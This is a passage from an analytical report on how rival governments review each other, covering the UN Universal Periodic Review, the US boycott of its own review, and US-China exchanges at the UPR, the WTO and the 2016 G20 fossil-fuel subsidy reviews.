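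The main practical argument for this view is that governments take part. By April 2013, Israel was the only country that had not appeared for its review, and it came back later that year. A state that attends has to describe its own conduct and answer for it in public, which is more than most courts could get from it. One of Carraro's interviewees cited North Korea, which accepted no recommendations in its first review and more than a hundred in its second.

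Participation now looks less secure, since the United States has missed its review twice. North Korea is also weak evidence for a gentle procedure, because it loses nothing by accepting recommendations and has since become a more aggressive reviewer. Schmidt's finding that reviews led governments to release more political prisoners is better evidence that such a procedure can do some good.

A gentle review can still be unfair, because a reviewer can be selective by congratulating its friends and politely advising its rivals. But gentleness can make selectivity matter less, because a government loses little when a rival treats it unfairly. Defenders of gentle review accept that governments also gain little from being treated well, because they want everyone to take part. Critics such as Schaefer think such a review is not worth joining.

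One compromise is to have experts establish the facts and governments apply the pressure. The United States and China came close to this in 2016, when each joined a panel with other governments and OECD staff to review the other's fossil-fuel subsidies. For the UN, Carraro recommends that governments use the committees' findings more systematically when they write their UPR recommendations. She has since proposed a shared database of recommendations from both procedures and a larger role for UN staff in coordinating them.

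A database would let anyone compare the experts' wording with each government's version, see which governments had asked for less, and check whether those governments had also asked less of their rivals. It would not stop a government from softening the experts' advice for a friend.

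## Whether governments dismiss criticism from rivals

Critics who call peer review worthless assume that governments ignore what their rivals say, while Terman's theory assumes only that governments give it less weight than what their friends say. The UPR helps test these claims because the state under review has to answer every recommendation, whoever made it. Terman and Voeten examined the answers to the same 41,066 recommendations they had scored for severity.

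### Answers to friends and to rivals

Governments accept 96 per cent of recommendations at severity 1 but only 56 per cent at severity 3. Friends tend to make milder recommendations, so theirs would be accepted more often even if no government cared who made them. To remove this advantage, Terman and Voeten compared recommendations of the same severity on the same broad issue, and again adjusted for the year and for the habits of each reviewer and each state under review.

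A government was then six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation if the reviewer's votes in the General Assembly were one standard deviation closer to its own. For the harshest recommendations, which scored 3, the difference was eight points.

| The reviewer's tie to the state under review | All recommendations | Harshest recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
| Votes one standard deviation closer | 6 points more likely to be accepted | 8 points more likely |
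| Supplies it with arms | More likely | More likely, by a slightly larger margin |
| Is a formal military ally | More likely, but only when the model omits affinity | Slightly larger effect |
| Gives it aid | More likely in some models | No reliable difference |

Governments accept 56 per cent of the harshest recommendations. If the eight-point effect is the same at every distance, they would accept roughly 40 per cent from a reviewer two standard deviations further away than average, and 72 per cent from a reviewer two standard deviations closer. The distant reviewer's rate is a little under a third lower than the average reviewer's, but governments would still accept many of its harshest recommendations. Open enemies may still dismiss each other's criticism entirely, but few pairs of governments are open enemies, so their answers would hardly affect the average.

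Terman argues that a critic's influence depends on what it could withhold. This fits arms suppliers better than aid donors, since governments did not reliably listen to donors more, perhaps because recipients doubt that a donor would cut aid over a refused recommendation. Terman and Voeten suggest that shared interests produce both alliances and similar votes, so the model cannot easily separate their effects. They also found that governments more often accepted recommendations from states with better human rights records than their own, though political ties mattered at least as much.

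Discounting may not explain the whole gap between friends and rivals. As with the severity scores, some of the gap may reflect shared views about rights, because a government is more likely to already want what a like-minded friend recommends. Terman and Voeten's eight issue groups are too broad to rule this out, since one of them covers torture, killings and the death penalty together. Some governments also ask their friends for recommendations, and a government is unlikely to refuse one it requested. Both possibilities would make the true discount smaller than six points. But accepting a recommendation is easy, so a government may accept a rival's for show and then do nothing about it, in which case the true discount would be larger than the answers suggest.

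Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and Terman and Voeten say they cannot tell from their results how the UPR affects governments' conduct. They cite a 2014 count by UPR Info, which found that within two and a half years governments had fully or partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 per cent of the others. Acceptance is therefore a weak sign of what a government will do. Part of the difference between the two rates must arise because governments accept what they already plan to do.

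### What Chinese citizens hear

A government also has to consider how its response to a rival will look at home. Foreign criticism might turn citizens against their government or lead them to defend it. The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones has studied which happens in China, where the state controls much of what people hear from abroad.

Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011 and checked whether the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported each one. It had reported 228, including some that had attracted little attention even abroad.

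The newspaper was about twice as likely to report American criticism as criticism from other Western sources, even after adjusting for how prominent the story was in the *New York Times*, and it barely reported criticism from non-Western countries. After deadly violence in Urumqi in 2009, Turkish ministers accused China of genocide. Chinese state media left that out and attacked French and American coverage instead. In the four weeks after a clash between Washington and Beijing, the newspaper carried about five times as much American criticism as usual. It carried less after Chinese leaders visited the United States, although the article's figure of "166% less" cannot be literally true.

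The newspaper reported only 0.4 per cent of the instances of criticism that gave new details, such as the names of people tortured or the number of protesters killed. Gruffydd-Jones infers that the party passes on criticism that readers will see as an attack on China, and censors criticism that would tell them something about their government. Nobody outside the party can confirm this motive, but the pattern is hard to explain as ordinary news judgement, since a minister's accusation of genocide would be newsworthy in any country.

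If that is the party's reasoning, American criticism should make Chinese citizens more content with their government. Gruffydd-Jones tested this in February 2016 with 1,200 Chinese internet users, randomly divided into three groups. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. The second read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and the third read nothing. Participants then said whether women's rights in China were good enough and whether they would sign a petition to improve them.

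American criticism reduced dissatisfaction with women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points, and willingness to sign the petition by about 7.7 points, compared with the group that read nothing. People therefore reacted against the criticism rather than simply discounting it, and those who took the greatest pride in their country reacted most strongly.

The African Union's criticism neither raised nor lowered dissatisfaction. Many of the 100 people interviewed in public places thought the African Union was sincere, but they often called it hypocritical because African countries had their own problems with gender equality. Criticism from a neutral body therefore avoided the backlash but did not persuade people, which is a problem for proposals that rely on neutral reviewers to persuade the public.

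Near the end of the survey, respondents who had read either criticism also read that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government "rather than the Chinese people". When they rated women's rights again, the backlash against the American criticism had disappeared. This suggests people had been defending their country, not the party. But the original statement had already named the government, and the same people were answering the same question again, so this result is less reliable than the main one.

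The experiment also provides little evidence about graver abuses. Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights because questions about torture or political prisoners could have put respondents at risk, and people might react differently to criticism of those abuses. But an earlier paper, *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China*, suggests that the backlash extends beyond surveys about women's rights. It used the timing of Barack Obama's 2011 meeting with the Tibetan leader and found that the meeting increased the Chinese public's belief that their country was democratic.

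### Who reads the criticism

In most experiments of this kind, researchers decide what people read, but in ordinary life people can skip articles that annoy them. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, therefore let 1,163 Chinese internet users choose among three headlines in June 2021. One reported that the United States had condemned China's response to COVID-19, another that foreign students in Guangzhou were getting vaccinated, and the third that monster movies were losing their appeal. He then randomly gave each person either the article on the American criticism or the one on movies, regardless of their choice.

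About a third of participants chose to read the criticism, and they were less nationalist than the rest. Reading it had almost no effect on them. Among participants who had chosen something else, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points, satisfaction with local government by 4.8 points, and belief that China is democratic by 5.2 points.

Yet the criticism did not improve opinions of how the government had handled the outbreak. The people who rallied to the government also became 5 to 6 points more likely to support independent inquiries into its early response. They seem to have resented the accusation but still wanted someone to check it, so a rival's criticism may increase demand for an inspection even when it wins the rival no sympathy.

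These effects are small, and they reflect only what reading the full article added, because everyone in the experiment had already seen the critical headline. The study is still relevant to an obscure forum such as the UPR, where few people will come across criticism unless they look for it, and those who look are the least likely to be provoked. A government that wants a backlash has to publicise the criticism itself, as the *People's Daily* did with American statements.

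### Answering with the critic's own record

When a government replies to criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct, often called whataboutism, it speaks partly to the critic's public. In research published in 2024, Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested how Americans respond to such replies.

An experiment in August and September 2021 gave 2,452 American adults two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly funded a candidate in a French election. In the other, it had mistreated refugees. The United States criticised the government and threatened to punish it. The foreign country, randomly chosen as Russia, Turkey or Germany, declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the Americans of double standards. The accusations concerned a recent American misdeed of the same kind, a similar one from decades earlier, or unrelated torture at Guantánamo Bay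 and elsewhere.

Compared with no comment, whataboutism cut approval of the American criticism by 18 percentage points and support for sanctions by 10. The old examples cut approval by 13 points and support for sanctions by 9. Mentioning torture cut approval by 7 points and made no clear difference to support for sanctions. A relevant comparison therefore did more damage than a change of subject, though changing the subject still lowered approval.

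The reply worked no better for a friendly country, contrary to what Chow and Levin had expected. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the accusation and by 22 points when Germany did. The results for Turkey were less consistent, perhaps because respondents knew about its role in the Syrian refugee crisis. In a follow-up with 3,200 people in January 2022, the effect persisted whether the American government dismissed the charge, admitted fault and described reforms, or defended its conduct.

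This result differs from that of the Chinese experiment, where the critic's identity mattered a great deal. One likely reason is that Chow and Levin told respondents that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation, whereas the Chinese respondents read a condemnation without evidence. A confirmed fact is harder than an opinion to reject just because it comes from a rival. The experiments also differ in other ways, including country and subject, so a proper test would present the same charge to the same public with and without confirmation.

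Whataboutism also leaves the original charge unanswered. It made Americans less willing to punish the offender mainly by making them doubt their own government's sincerity. It can backfire on the government that uses it. Gruffydd-Jones (2025), in *Call Me By Your Name*, found that news of racial discrimination in the United States worked well as propaganda for the Chinese government, but that people who read it also became more supportive of minority rights and judged China's own record more harshly. This is roughly what Macaj's argument about consistency would lead us to expect, since a government that condemns discrimination abroad reminds its citizens of the rule against it.

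### What governments do after a review

Schmidt's study of the review lottery can show whether a review changes conduct, and it found small effects. Formal answers and public opinion cannot show whether conduct changed.

Governments issued amnesties to political opponents in 2.4 per cent of years without a review and 4.4 per cent of years with one. The chance that a government would start prosecuting its own officials for past abuses rose from 13.5 to 18.2 per cent in review years. Governments set up only one new truth commission in a review year, compared with 28 in other years. All these effects appeared only in the year of the review, not in the years around it. The amnesty result is the most reliable, because the others weaken when Schmidt allows for the 56 governments whose review dates depended on their seats on the Council.

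His figures do not separate the influence of friends from that of rivals, but one of his examples shows that a formal refusal may reveal little about what a government does. In 2012 Pakistan accepted every recommendation except one from the United States, which asked it to stop silencing dissent in the province of Balochistan and to prosecute torture and disappearances. But Pakistan had announced an amnesty for Baloch rebels before the review, and in 2010 it had begun nine trials of officials for human rights abuses, after several governments raised the subject in 2008. Pakistan may have had its own reasons for both steps, but a researcher who counted only its answers would have recorded that it dismissed the American criticism.

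### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A rival's accusation is hardest for a government to deal with when it is true. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union denied one such accusation for six years before admitting it was true.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. Large early-warning radars can also help guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted.

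Soviet officials could easily have dismissed the American complaint as point-scoring. Ronald Reagan had called their country an evil empire, and in March 1983 he had announced a missile defence programme that threatened the treaty. When his administration accused Moscow of a violation, Soviet officials pointed to the new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Some American specialists agreed that those radars were of doubtful legality under the treaty, but that did not make the Siberian radar legal.

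In September 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen and a group of experts inspect the unfinished radar site. All three congressmen were Democrats, so they had less reason than Reagan's officials to want the accusation confirmed. They doubted that the radar could guide interceptors, as the administration's hard-liners feared, but they did not confirm the Soviet claim that it was for tracking spacecraft. Moscow stopped construction the next month and later offered to turn the site into an international space centre, but the Americans insisted on demolition. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to demolish it, and in October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

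The denial became untenable partly because the rule concerned where a radar stood and which way it faced, and satellites could show both. The Soviet Union therefore had to defend the radar on the basis of its purpose. This defence became less convincing as the building took shape, because it looked like the early-warning radars the Soviet Union had built elsewhere. But the building had been in plain view since 1983, so visible evidence alone cannot explain why Moscow gave way in 1989.

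By then the Soviet Union had new leaders and a stronger reason to admit the violation. American officials said that they would not sign a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty. He and Shevardnadze had inherited the radar from earlier leaders, so they could admit the violation without accepting personal blame, and the admission suited their policy of openness. Soviet insiders later explained that planners had chosen the inland site because building in the far north, where the existing treaty would have allowed a radar, would have cost much more.

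It is impossible to tell from one case which of these reasons mattered most, but the others would probably have had little effect without the satellite pictures. The rival also got its way, which Terman's theory allows when the rival controls something the target wants. Satellites could not detect an AI company skipping a safety test, so a government could keep denying it for longer.

### Refusing to be reviewed

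A government can also avoid a rival's criticism by staying away. Israel was the first to do so in the UPR, when it failed to appear on 29 January 2013 in protest at what it called the Council's bias against it. The Council postponed the review. Germany and other friends of Israel pressed it to take part, and it attended on 29 October. Schmidt reports that its delegation opened by announcing that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Libya, Syria and other hostile governments commended the release and called for more.

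The United States has stayed away for longer. Donald Trump left the Council in both terms, but in the first his government still submitted a report and attended its review in 2020. The United States stopped commenting on other countries from the day of his second inauguration in January 2025, according to *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System* by C-Fam, a conservative group that lobbies at the UN. NDTV's *US Fails To Appear For Its Mandatory UN Human Rights Review* (2025) reports that the country announced in August that it would boycott its own review, and that it did not attend on 7 November.

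The Council moved the review to 10 November 2026, and the United States stayed away again. The State Department told the Associated Press, "We give no credibility to the agency" (*UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). It accused the Council of "anti-American rhetoric" and of failing to condemn the worst violators. The department used the critics' argument about selectivity to reject the whole forum without answering any particular charge.

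States also reacted selectively to the boycott. A transcript published by the United Nations (2025) records that China regretted Washington's "lack of respect" for the review and complained that the Council's decision was "not strong enough". Cuba said that the American government was afraid of the result. The European Union, whose members include many American allies, said only that it "regrets any situation in which full engagement with the mechanism does not occur", and named the United States as an example. Outlook India (2026) reports that the EU's representative repeated the sentence a year later with the word "again" added.

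In L'Orient Today's *US snubs UN meeting on its human rights record*, a Western diplomat calls the first US absence "a blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies" because it spared them from having to comment on Trump's record. By Terman's reasoning, the United States avoided the criticism it would have found hardest to dismiss, although allies that nervous might not have said much.

American diplomats had attended earlier reviews and dismissed criticism from China and Cuba. Their absence this time might mean that such criticism does harm the United States, or that the administration gains more at home by scorning the UN than by defending itself there. The State Department's stated reasons fit either explanation.

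An absence has such a large effect because the Council holds that a review cannot go ahead without the state concerned. UPR Info defends this rule, arguing that a dialogue without the main participant would become a "unilateral exercise". According to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026), even North Korea attends, and UN insiders also worry that reviewing an absent state would encourage other governments to stay away. But the rule lets any government stop its own review if it accepts some bad publicity. Nicaragua also stopped cooperating in 2025.

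Campaigners want governments that refuse review to face greater consequences from the Council. The International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva-based group, calls for closer scrutiny of the United States in *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council on the country in March 2027, with victims taking part. UPR Info would bar any government that refuses its own review from speaking in other countries' reviews. A ban might deter a government that wants to criticise its rivals there, but the United States has already stopped doing so.

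Israel returned to the review after nine months partly because governments it valued wanted it to. Few allies of the United States have comparable influence over it. The Council has moved the review of the United States to its session of 18 to 29 January 2027 and has put off deciding what to do if the United States does not attend.

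## How the United States and China have reviewed each other

Until the American boycott, the United States and China could regularly judge each other's human rights records in public at the UPR. They have also reviewed each other's trade policies at the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 2006, and in 2016 they examined each other's fossil fuel subsidies. The human rights and trade reviews come close to point-scoring, meaning criticism made to damage a rival or impress an audience, but the subsidy reviews were calm.

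### American requests to China

China underwent the UPR in 2009, 2013, 2018 and January 2024. The United States made 15 recommendations in the last three reviews, and China accepted one.

The request China accepted dates from 2013. It asked China to protect minorities, "including Tibetans, Uighurs, and Mongolians", in accordance with its own constitution and international commitments (UPR Info, *Responses to Recommendations & Voluntary Pledges*, 2014). China could agree to that without admitting any fault. It refused an American request to stop using detention and disappearance to silence activists. It also refused a request to ratify the main UN treaty on civil and political rights and to end "re-education through labour", under which the police could lock people up for years without trial.

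China had no objection to closing the labour camps, since it accepted similar requests from Germany, France and Sweden, and it abolished the system in December 2013. But the American request also called for China to ratify the treaty, and China refused almost every state that asked for outright ratification. Small differences in phrasing mattered a good deal. China agreed when New Zealand asked it to move towards ratification "at the earliest possible date", but not when Norway asked it to do so "in the near future".

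UPR Info's *Responses to Recommendations* (2019) records that the United States made four requests of China in 2018, and that China noted all of them. The United States asked China to narrow its definition of subversion, to close the internment camps in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uighurs live, and to stop interfering in the selection of Tibetan lamas. It also asked China to release people imprisoned for defending human rights, and named four. This request was the easiest to check. Wang Quanzhang, a lawyer, was released in 2020 and Tashi Wangchuk, a campaigner for the Tibetan language, in 2021, both when their sentences ended. The scholar Ilham Tohti is serving a life sentence, and in 2019 a court sentenced the journalist Huang Qi to 12 years.

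By 2024 the American list of requests to China had grown to eight. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024), 161 delegations made statements at China's review, which gave each about 52 seconds. The American requests included "unhindered and meaningful" UN access to Xinjiang and Tibet, an end to forced labour and forced sterilisation, and the repeal of Hong Kong's National Security Law.

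China turned down all eight. In its written answers, an addendum to the *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024), it dismissed six of them as "based on false information". It answered the request for UN access by saying that visits must respect its sovereignty, and the request to free detainees by saying that it strictly prohibits arbitrary detention. It listed all eight as "rejected", a category that is not in the UPR's rules.

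| Review | Requests from the rival | Accepted | Accepted in part | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2013 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| China, 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| China, 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| United States, 2020 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

China gave other critics much the same answers it gave the United States, so rivalry alone may not explain its refusals. In 2024 it refused all four of Britain's requests and six of Germany's eight. The two it accepted from Germany were a general request to respect the rights of minorities, "including in Xinjiang and Tibet", and a request to restore the rule of law in Hong Kong, both of which China said it had already carried out. Sweden made nearly the same request about minorities but asked for "urgent steps", and China rejected it because "there is no need for urgent steps".

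China therefore seems to have judged requests largely by whether accepting them would concede a violation. In 2013 the United States made a request that China could accept without conceding one, and China accepted it. The United States made no such request in 2018 or 2024, so it is unclear whether China would still accept a mild request from Washington. China's acceptance in 2013 also meant very little, because within a few years it was detaining Uighurs on a huge scale.

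American officials may have been scoring points, expecting these refusals and wanting them on record. But other countries made the same charges. Austria, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands also asked China in 2024 to abolish coercive boarding schools for minority children, and several states asked it to carry out the recommendations of a 2022 report on Xinjiang by staff of the UN's human rights office. China called that report "completely illegal and void" and noted that the Human Rights Council, whose members are governments, had rejected a draft decision about it. The decision would only have scheduled a debate, and it failed by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

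### Chinese requests to the United States

The United States went through reviews in 2010, 2015 and 2020. In the last of these, on 9 November 2020, China made nine recommendations, which appear in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2020). Five concerned how Americans live and how their government treats people at home:

- root out "systemic racism" and address police brutality
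- deal with the proliferation of guns
- combat religious intolerance and xenophobic violence
- reduce the gap between rich and poor
- stop locking up migrants, including children

The other four concerned foreign policy or China itself. China asked the United States to stop interfering in other countries "under the pretext of human rights", lift sanctions, and stop torture and military intervention abroad. It also wanted American politicians to stop "politicizing and stigmatizing" the COVID-19 pandemic. President Donald Trump had spent much of that year blaming China for the disease.

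Trump's ambassador in Geneva answered the criticism within days. In *Press Statement by Ambassador Andrew Bremberg* (2020), he said that accusations of systemic racism in criminal justice did "not accurately reflect the situation in the United States". He attributed them to "a few delegations", which he did not name.

The formal answers came in March 2021, when Joe Biden was president, and were quite different. In an addendum to the *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2021), the United States supported China's request on systemic racism in full, supported the other four domestic requests in part, and refused the four on foreign policy and the pandemic. The Advocates for Human Rights, an American campaigning group, described the change in *At the UN Human Rights Council, Biden Administration Does an About-Face* (2021). Biden's officials could accept the criticism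 without blaming themselves, much as Gorbachev's government could admit to a radar it had inherited.

Their answers show little sign that requests were discounted because of who made them. The United States gave full or partial support to five of Russia's six requests and to four of Germany's five. It also supported an Iranian request to end systemic racism. It refused Germany's request for a moratorium on the death penalty, as it did for almost every other ally that asked for one. It supported none of Syria's six requests, which were all about American sanctions or American conduct abroad.

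The American method partly explains this. When recommendations contained "inaccurate assumptions or assertions", US officials decided on them by "looking past their rhetoric to the proposed action or objective". The addendum to the *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2015) shows that they used almost the same wording after the 2015 review. In its 2024 answers, China instead cited the premise of a request as the reason for refusing it.

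American support for a recommendation did not necessarily mean a change in policy, though, because the United States said it would support requests to do what it was already doing, without implying that its efforts had been unsuccessful. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Universal Periodic Review Outcomes* (2021), the United States said it had accepted 280 of 347 recommendations in whole or in part, while the Council's president counted 263 supported, 67 noted and 17 with further clarification.

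Refusing a recommendation also has a lasting effect, because each review concentrates on what the state accepted last time. To prepare for its second review, the United States compiled a list, *First Cycle UPR Recommendations Supported in Whole or in Part* (2016), that left out everything it had turned down in 2011.

Some of China's nine requests were more credible than others. Many American allies also raised police violence and racism, so even listeners who distrusted China had reason to take those points seriously. In its request about the pandemic, China was complaining about remarks aimed at its own government, and few listeners would have taken it as concern for Americans' health.

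### How China gathers praise

Most governments that speak at China's reviews do not criticise it. In 2024, governments made opposing requests about China's ethnic minorities. Denmark asked China to "abolish immediately" the boarding schools it imposes on Tibetan children. Cuba asked it to strengthen the standard of written and spoken Chinese in minority areas, and Russia asked it to improve the Chinese of people in Xinjiang. China accepted the Cuban and Russian requests and rejected the Danish one.

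China's critics say that it organises this praise. Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2024), a network of campaigning groups, told a commission of the US Congress that Beijing had run a "high-pressure campaign to coerce UN member states into echoing its talking points". In *Written Testimony of Dr. Rana Siu Inboden* (2024), Inboden told the same hearing that Beijing manipulated its review to prevent a fair assessment. The hearing opened with a complaint about "pampering praise" from China's allies (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *The PRC's Universal Periodic Review and the Real State of Human Rights*, 2024). Congress set up the commission to monitor China, and its witnesses were hardly neutral. But AFP's *China human rights record blasted, praised at UN* (2024) reports that diplomats as well as activists described intense Chinese lobbying before the Council adopted the outcome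 of the review that July.

The wording of the recommendations also suggests a common source. In 2024 Congo, Djibouti, Malawi and Mozambique all asked China, in nearly the same words, to carry out its Human Rights Action Plan for 2021–2025. Equatorial Guinea recommended that China "build and use the National Cultural Park", and Syria that it develop its "rehabilitation assistive device industry" faster. A diplomat in Geneva would be unlikely to think of either unprompted. In 2018 the United Arab Emirates made the same request about minimum wages and salary guidelines twice, in slightly different English, as if someone had translated one text two ways. Friendly delegations might have copied from China's published plans, so this doesn't prove that Chinese diplomats supplied the wording.

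*China's UPR* (2024), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group critical of Beijing, tracked how many governments sent China written questions before each of its four reviews. It also counted those that made at least one recommendation beginning with "continue", which usually implies that China is on the right track.

| Review of China | Governments sending advance questions | Governments making a "continue" recommendation |
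|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9 | 16 |
| 2013 | not reliable | 64 |
| 2018 | not given here | 81 |
| 2024 | 36 | 83 |

Jamestown's list for 2013 has eight governments but omits Britain and the United States, which the UN Human Rights Council lists among that year's questioners. Jamestown's figure for 2024 matches the UN's list.

Praise accounts for much of the rise from 9 to 36 governments sending questions, which Jamestown takes as a sign of "heightened global scrutiny". By Jamestown's own classification, 16 of the 36 sent questions that praised China's record, whereas none of the nine did in 2009. Cuba, for instance, quoted a Communist Party report on a public health programme and asked China to "share some good practices". At most 20 governments asked anything awkward, but that is still about twice as many as in 2009, so criticism grew too. In 2024, 18 governments raised abuses in Hong Kong,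 compared with six in 2018.

The number of recommendations to China that begin with "continue" stopped growing after 2018, and Jamestown concludes that Beijing may have reached the limit of its ability to persuade. New Zealand used to begin its requests with the word but made blunt demands in 2024. The State of Palestine had not used it in earlier reviews of China but began all three of its 2024 recommendations with it, perhaps because it wanted Chinese support over the war in Gaza. The word is a rough guide to support for China, since critics can also ask a government to "continue" a reform, as several Western states did.

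Praise helps China in two ways. It takes up speaking time, particularly at the adoption of the outcome, where other countries share 20 minutes. In July 2024 the list of speakers began with Trinidad and Tobago, drawn at random, and continued alphabetically. Fifteen countries spoke before time ran out, including the United States, Britain, Russia, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Praise also raises the acceptance rate. After the 2018 review a vice foreign minister, Le Yucheng, announced that China had accepted 284 of 346 recommendations and said this proved "wide recognition" of its record, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Strategies for Making China's 4th UPR Effective in Stopping Atrocity Crimes*. In 2024 the rate fell from 82 to 68 per cent.

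The American reviews have attracted nothing like this. Only 12 governments sent the United States advance questions in 2020, including China, Iran and Syria as well as Britain, Canada and Germany.

At the adoption in 2024, China's ambassador, Chen Xu, told critics to "stop using human rights as a pretext or as a weapon to attack China", AFP reported. The American ambassador, Michele Taylor, said that China had "rejected numerous constructive recommendations".

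### Trade policy reviews

The WTO reviews the trade policies of all its members, and reviews the largest traders every three years. Its rules bar governments from using the reviews to enforce trade obligations. WTO staff write a report on the country, the government writes its own, and other members send written questions. The members then meet in private, and an ambassador from another country leads the discussion. The WTO publishes the reports and, later, the minutes, but the review produces no recommendations for the country to accept or refuse.

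The United States and China have been harsh with each other in trade reviews, even though trade is a much less delicate subject than torture and professional staff set out the facts before anyone speaks. At China's review in July 2024, the American delegation accused China of a state-led, non-market approach to the economy that damages workers and companies elsewhere. At the American review in December 2022, the Chinese ambassador, Li Chenggang, called the United States a bully and a wrecker of the multilateral trading system. He also accused it of double standards on industrial policy and of disrupting the world's supply chains.

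He could point to recent disputes over American trade measures. Five days before that review began, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Three days later, China filed a new case over American restrictions on exports of advanced computer chips.

Other members' comments matter more for judging these exchanges. In 2022 the European Union, whose members are mostly American allies, objected to new US tax credits for electric cars that favoured vehicles assembled in North America. China later brought a WTO case against the same credits. Many members also wanted the United States to stop blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. At China's review in 2024, the European Union raised subsidies and excess industrial capacity, as the United States had. Many developing countries thanked China for investment or for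 letting in their exports duty-free.

In trade, then, an outsider who discounted everything Washington and Beijing said could still find the main charges confirmed by a third party that had disputes with both. The subsidies hurt European companies, so European governments had the same kind of reason to speak up as the members of the OECD's bribery group.

The reviews settled none of these disputes. Neither government gave up the policies the other had attacked, though a trade review gives them no formal occasion to do so.

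### The subsidy reviews of 2016

In 2009 the leaders of the G20 promised to phase out "inefficient fossil fuel subsidies that encourage wasteful consumption". They did not agree on what made a subsidy inefficient, so each government could decide for itself, and some, including Britain's, said they had none. The G20 later invited members to volunteer for peer review. In December 2013, while Joe Biden, then vice-president, was visiting Beijing, the United States and China announced that they would review each other.

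Each government first wrote a report on its own subsidies, and then a panel examined the report and questioned officials. The governments under review chose whom to invite. China, Germany and Mexico examined the United States, while the United States, Germany and Indonesia examined China, with the IMF taking part. Each rival was therefore one of several members on the other's panel, and the OECD chaired both panels and edited both reports.

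The two governments published the results in September 2016, around the G20 summit that China hosted in Hangzhou. The United States listed 16 subsidies that it considered inefficient, worth about $8 billion a year. Most were tax breaks for producers, such as the right to deduct many drilling costs immediately, while other businesses must spread investment costs over years. China listed nine, worth about $14.5 billion a year, including support for fuel used in transport and fishing.

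The panels largely accepted these lists and encouraged the governments to carry out the reforms they already had in mind. This suited Barack Obama's administration, which had asked Congress year after year to repeal the same tax breaks. A panel that included China had now examined the case for repeal, and the criticism fell on Congress, which took no part in the review. China had started to cut fuel subsidies for city buses and fishing boats in 2015.

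Both lists had large omissions. The American one covered federal measures but not those of the states, although oil and coal states give producers their own tax breaks. Neither government listed its financing of coal, oil and gas projects abroad. The largest omission by far from both lists was the damage from pollution that fuel prices do not cover. IMF economists who counted it in 2015 estimated that year's subsidies at about $2.3 trillion in China and $700 billion in the United States. Many governments reject so broad a definition, but the gap between these estimates and the lists shows how easily a government can look candid when it chooses what to count.

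The reviews had little visible effect on the subsidies. In 2017 Congress abolished one of the tax breaks on the American list, a deduction for domestic manufacturing, but it did so for every industry as part of a general tax reform. The deduction for drilling costs survived, and in 2025 Congress made it more valuable to large companies. China's bus and fishing subsidies continued to shrink, as the government had planned before the panel reported. But since 2024 China has paid coal-fired power stations to keep capacity available. At the UPR that year the Marshall Islands, a country threatened by rising seas, asked China to suspend its financing of coal-fired plants. China replied that "financial support to coal-fired power plant is still needed".

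The 2016 reviews were polite and candid within limits, but they changed little. They were still better than an exchange of insults, because both governments publicly listed measures that they themselves called inefficient, with sums attached, and anyone can now check what became of those measures. Neither government has produced anything comparable in the UPR about the other's main complaints.

### What made the difference

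| | Universal Periodic Review | WTO trade policy review | G20 subsidy review, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed | Any government that signed up | Any WTO member, after a staff report | Three invited governments, with the OECD in the chair |
| In public? | Yes, with each request under the name of its author | Closed meeting, published documents | Private discussions, published reports |
| Subject | How a government treats people | Trade barriers and subsidies | Subsidies that each government had listed itself |
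| Who wrote the criticism | Each reviewing government | Each reviewing government | The panel jointly, with the OECD as editor |
| Tone between the two | Accusatory | Accusatory | Cooperative |
| Result | China accepted 1 request of 15; the United States accepted 5 of 9, mostly in part | No formal answers and no visible change | Agreed lists, and few reforms that the review clearly caused |

Better relations in 2016 cannot fully explain the calm. Relations were better on climate. Obama and Xi Jinping had announced joint targets in 2014, and they formally joined the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou just before the summit. But relations were tense elsewhere. In March 2016, within six months of the subsidy reports, the United States led 12 governments in a statement to the Human Rights Council condemning China's arrests of lawyers and activists. A Chinese diplomat responded by criticizing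 the United States over Guantánamo Bay, gun violence and racism.

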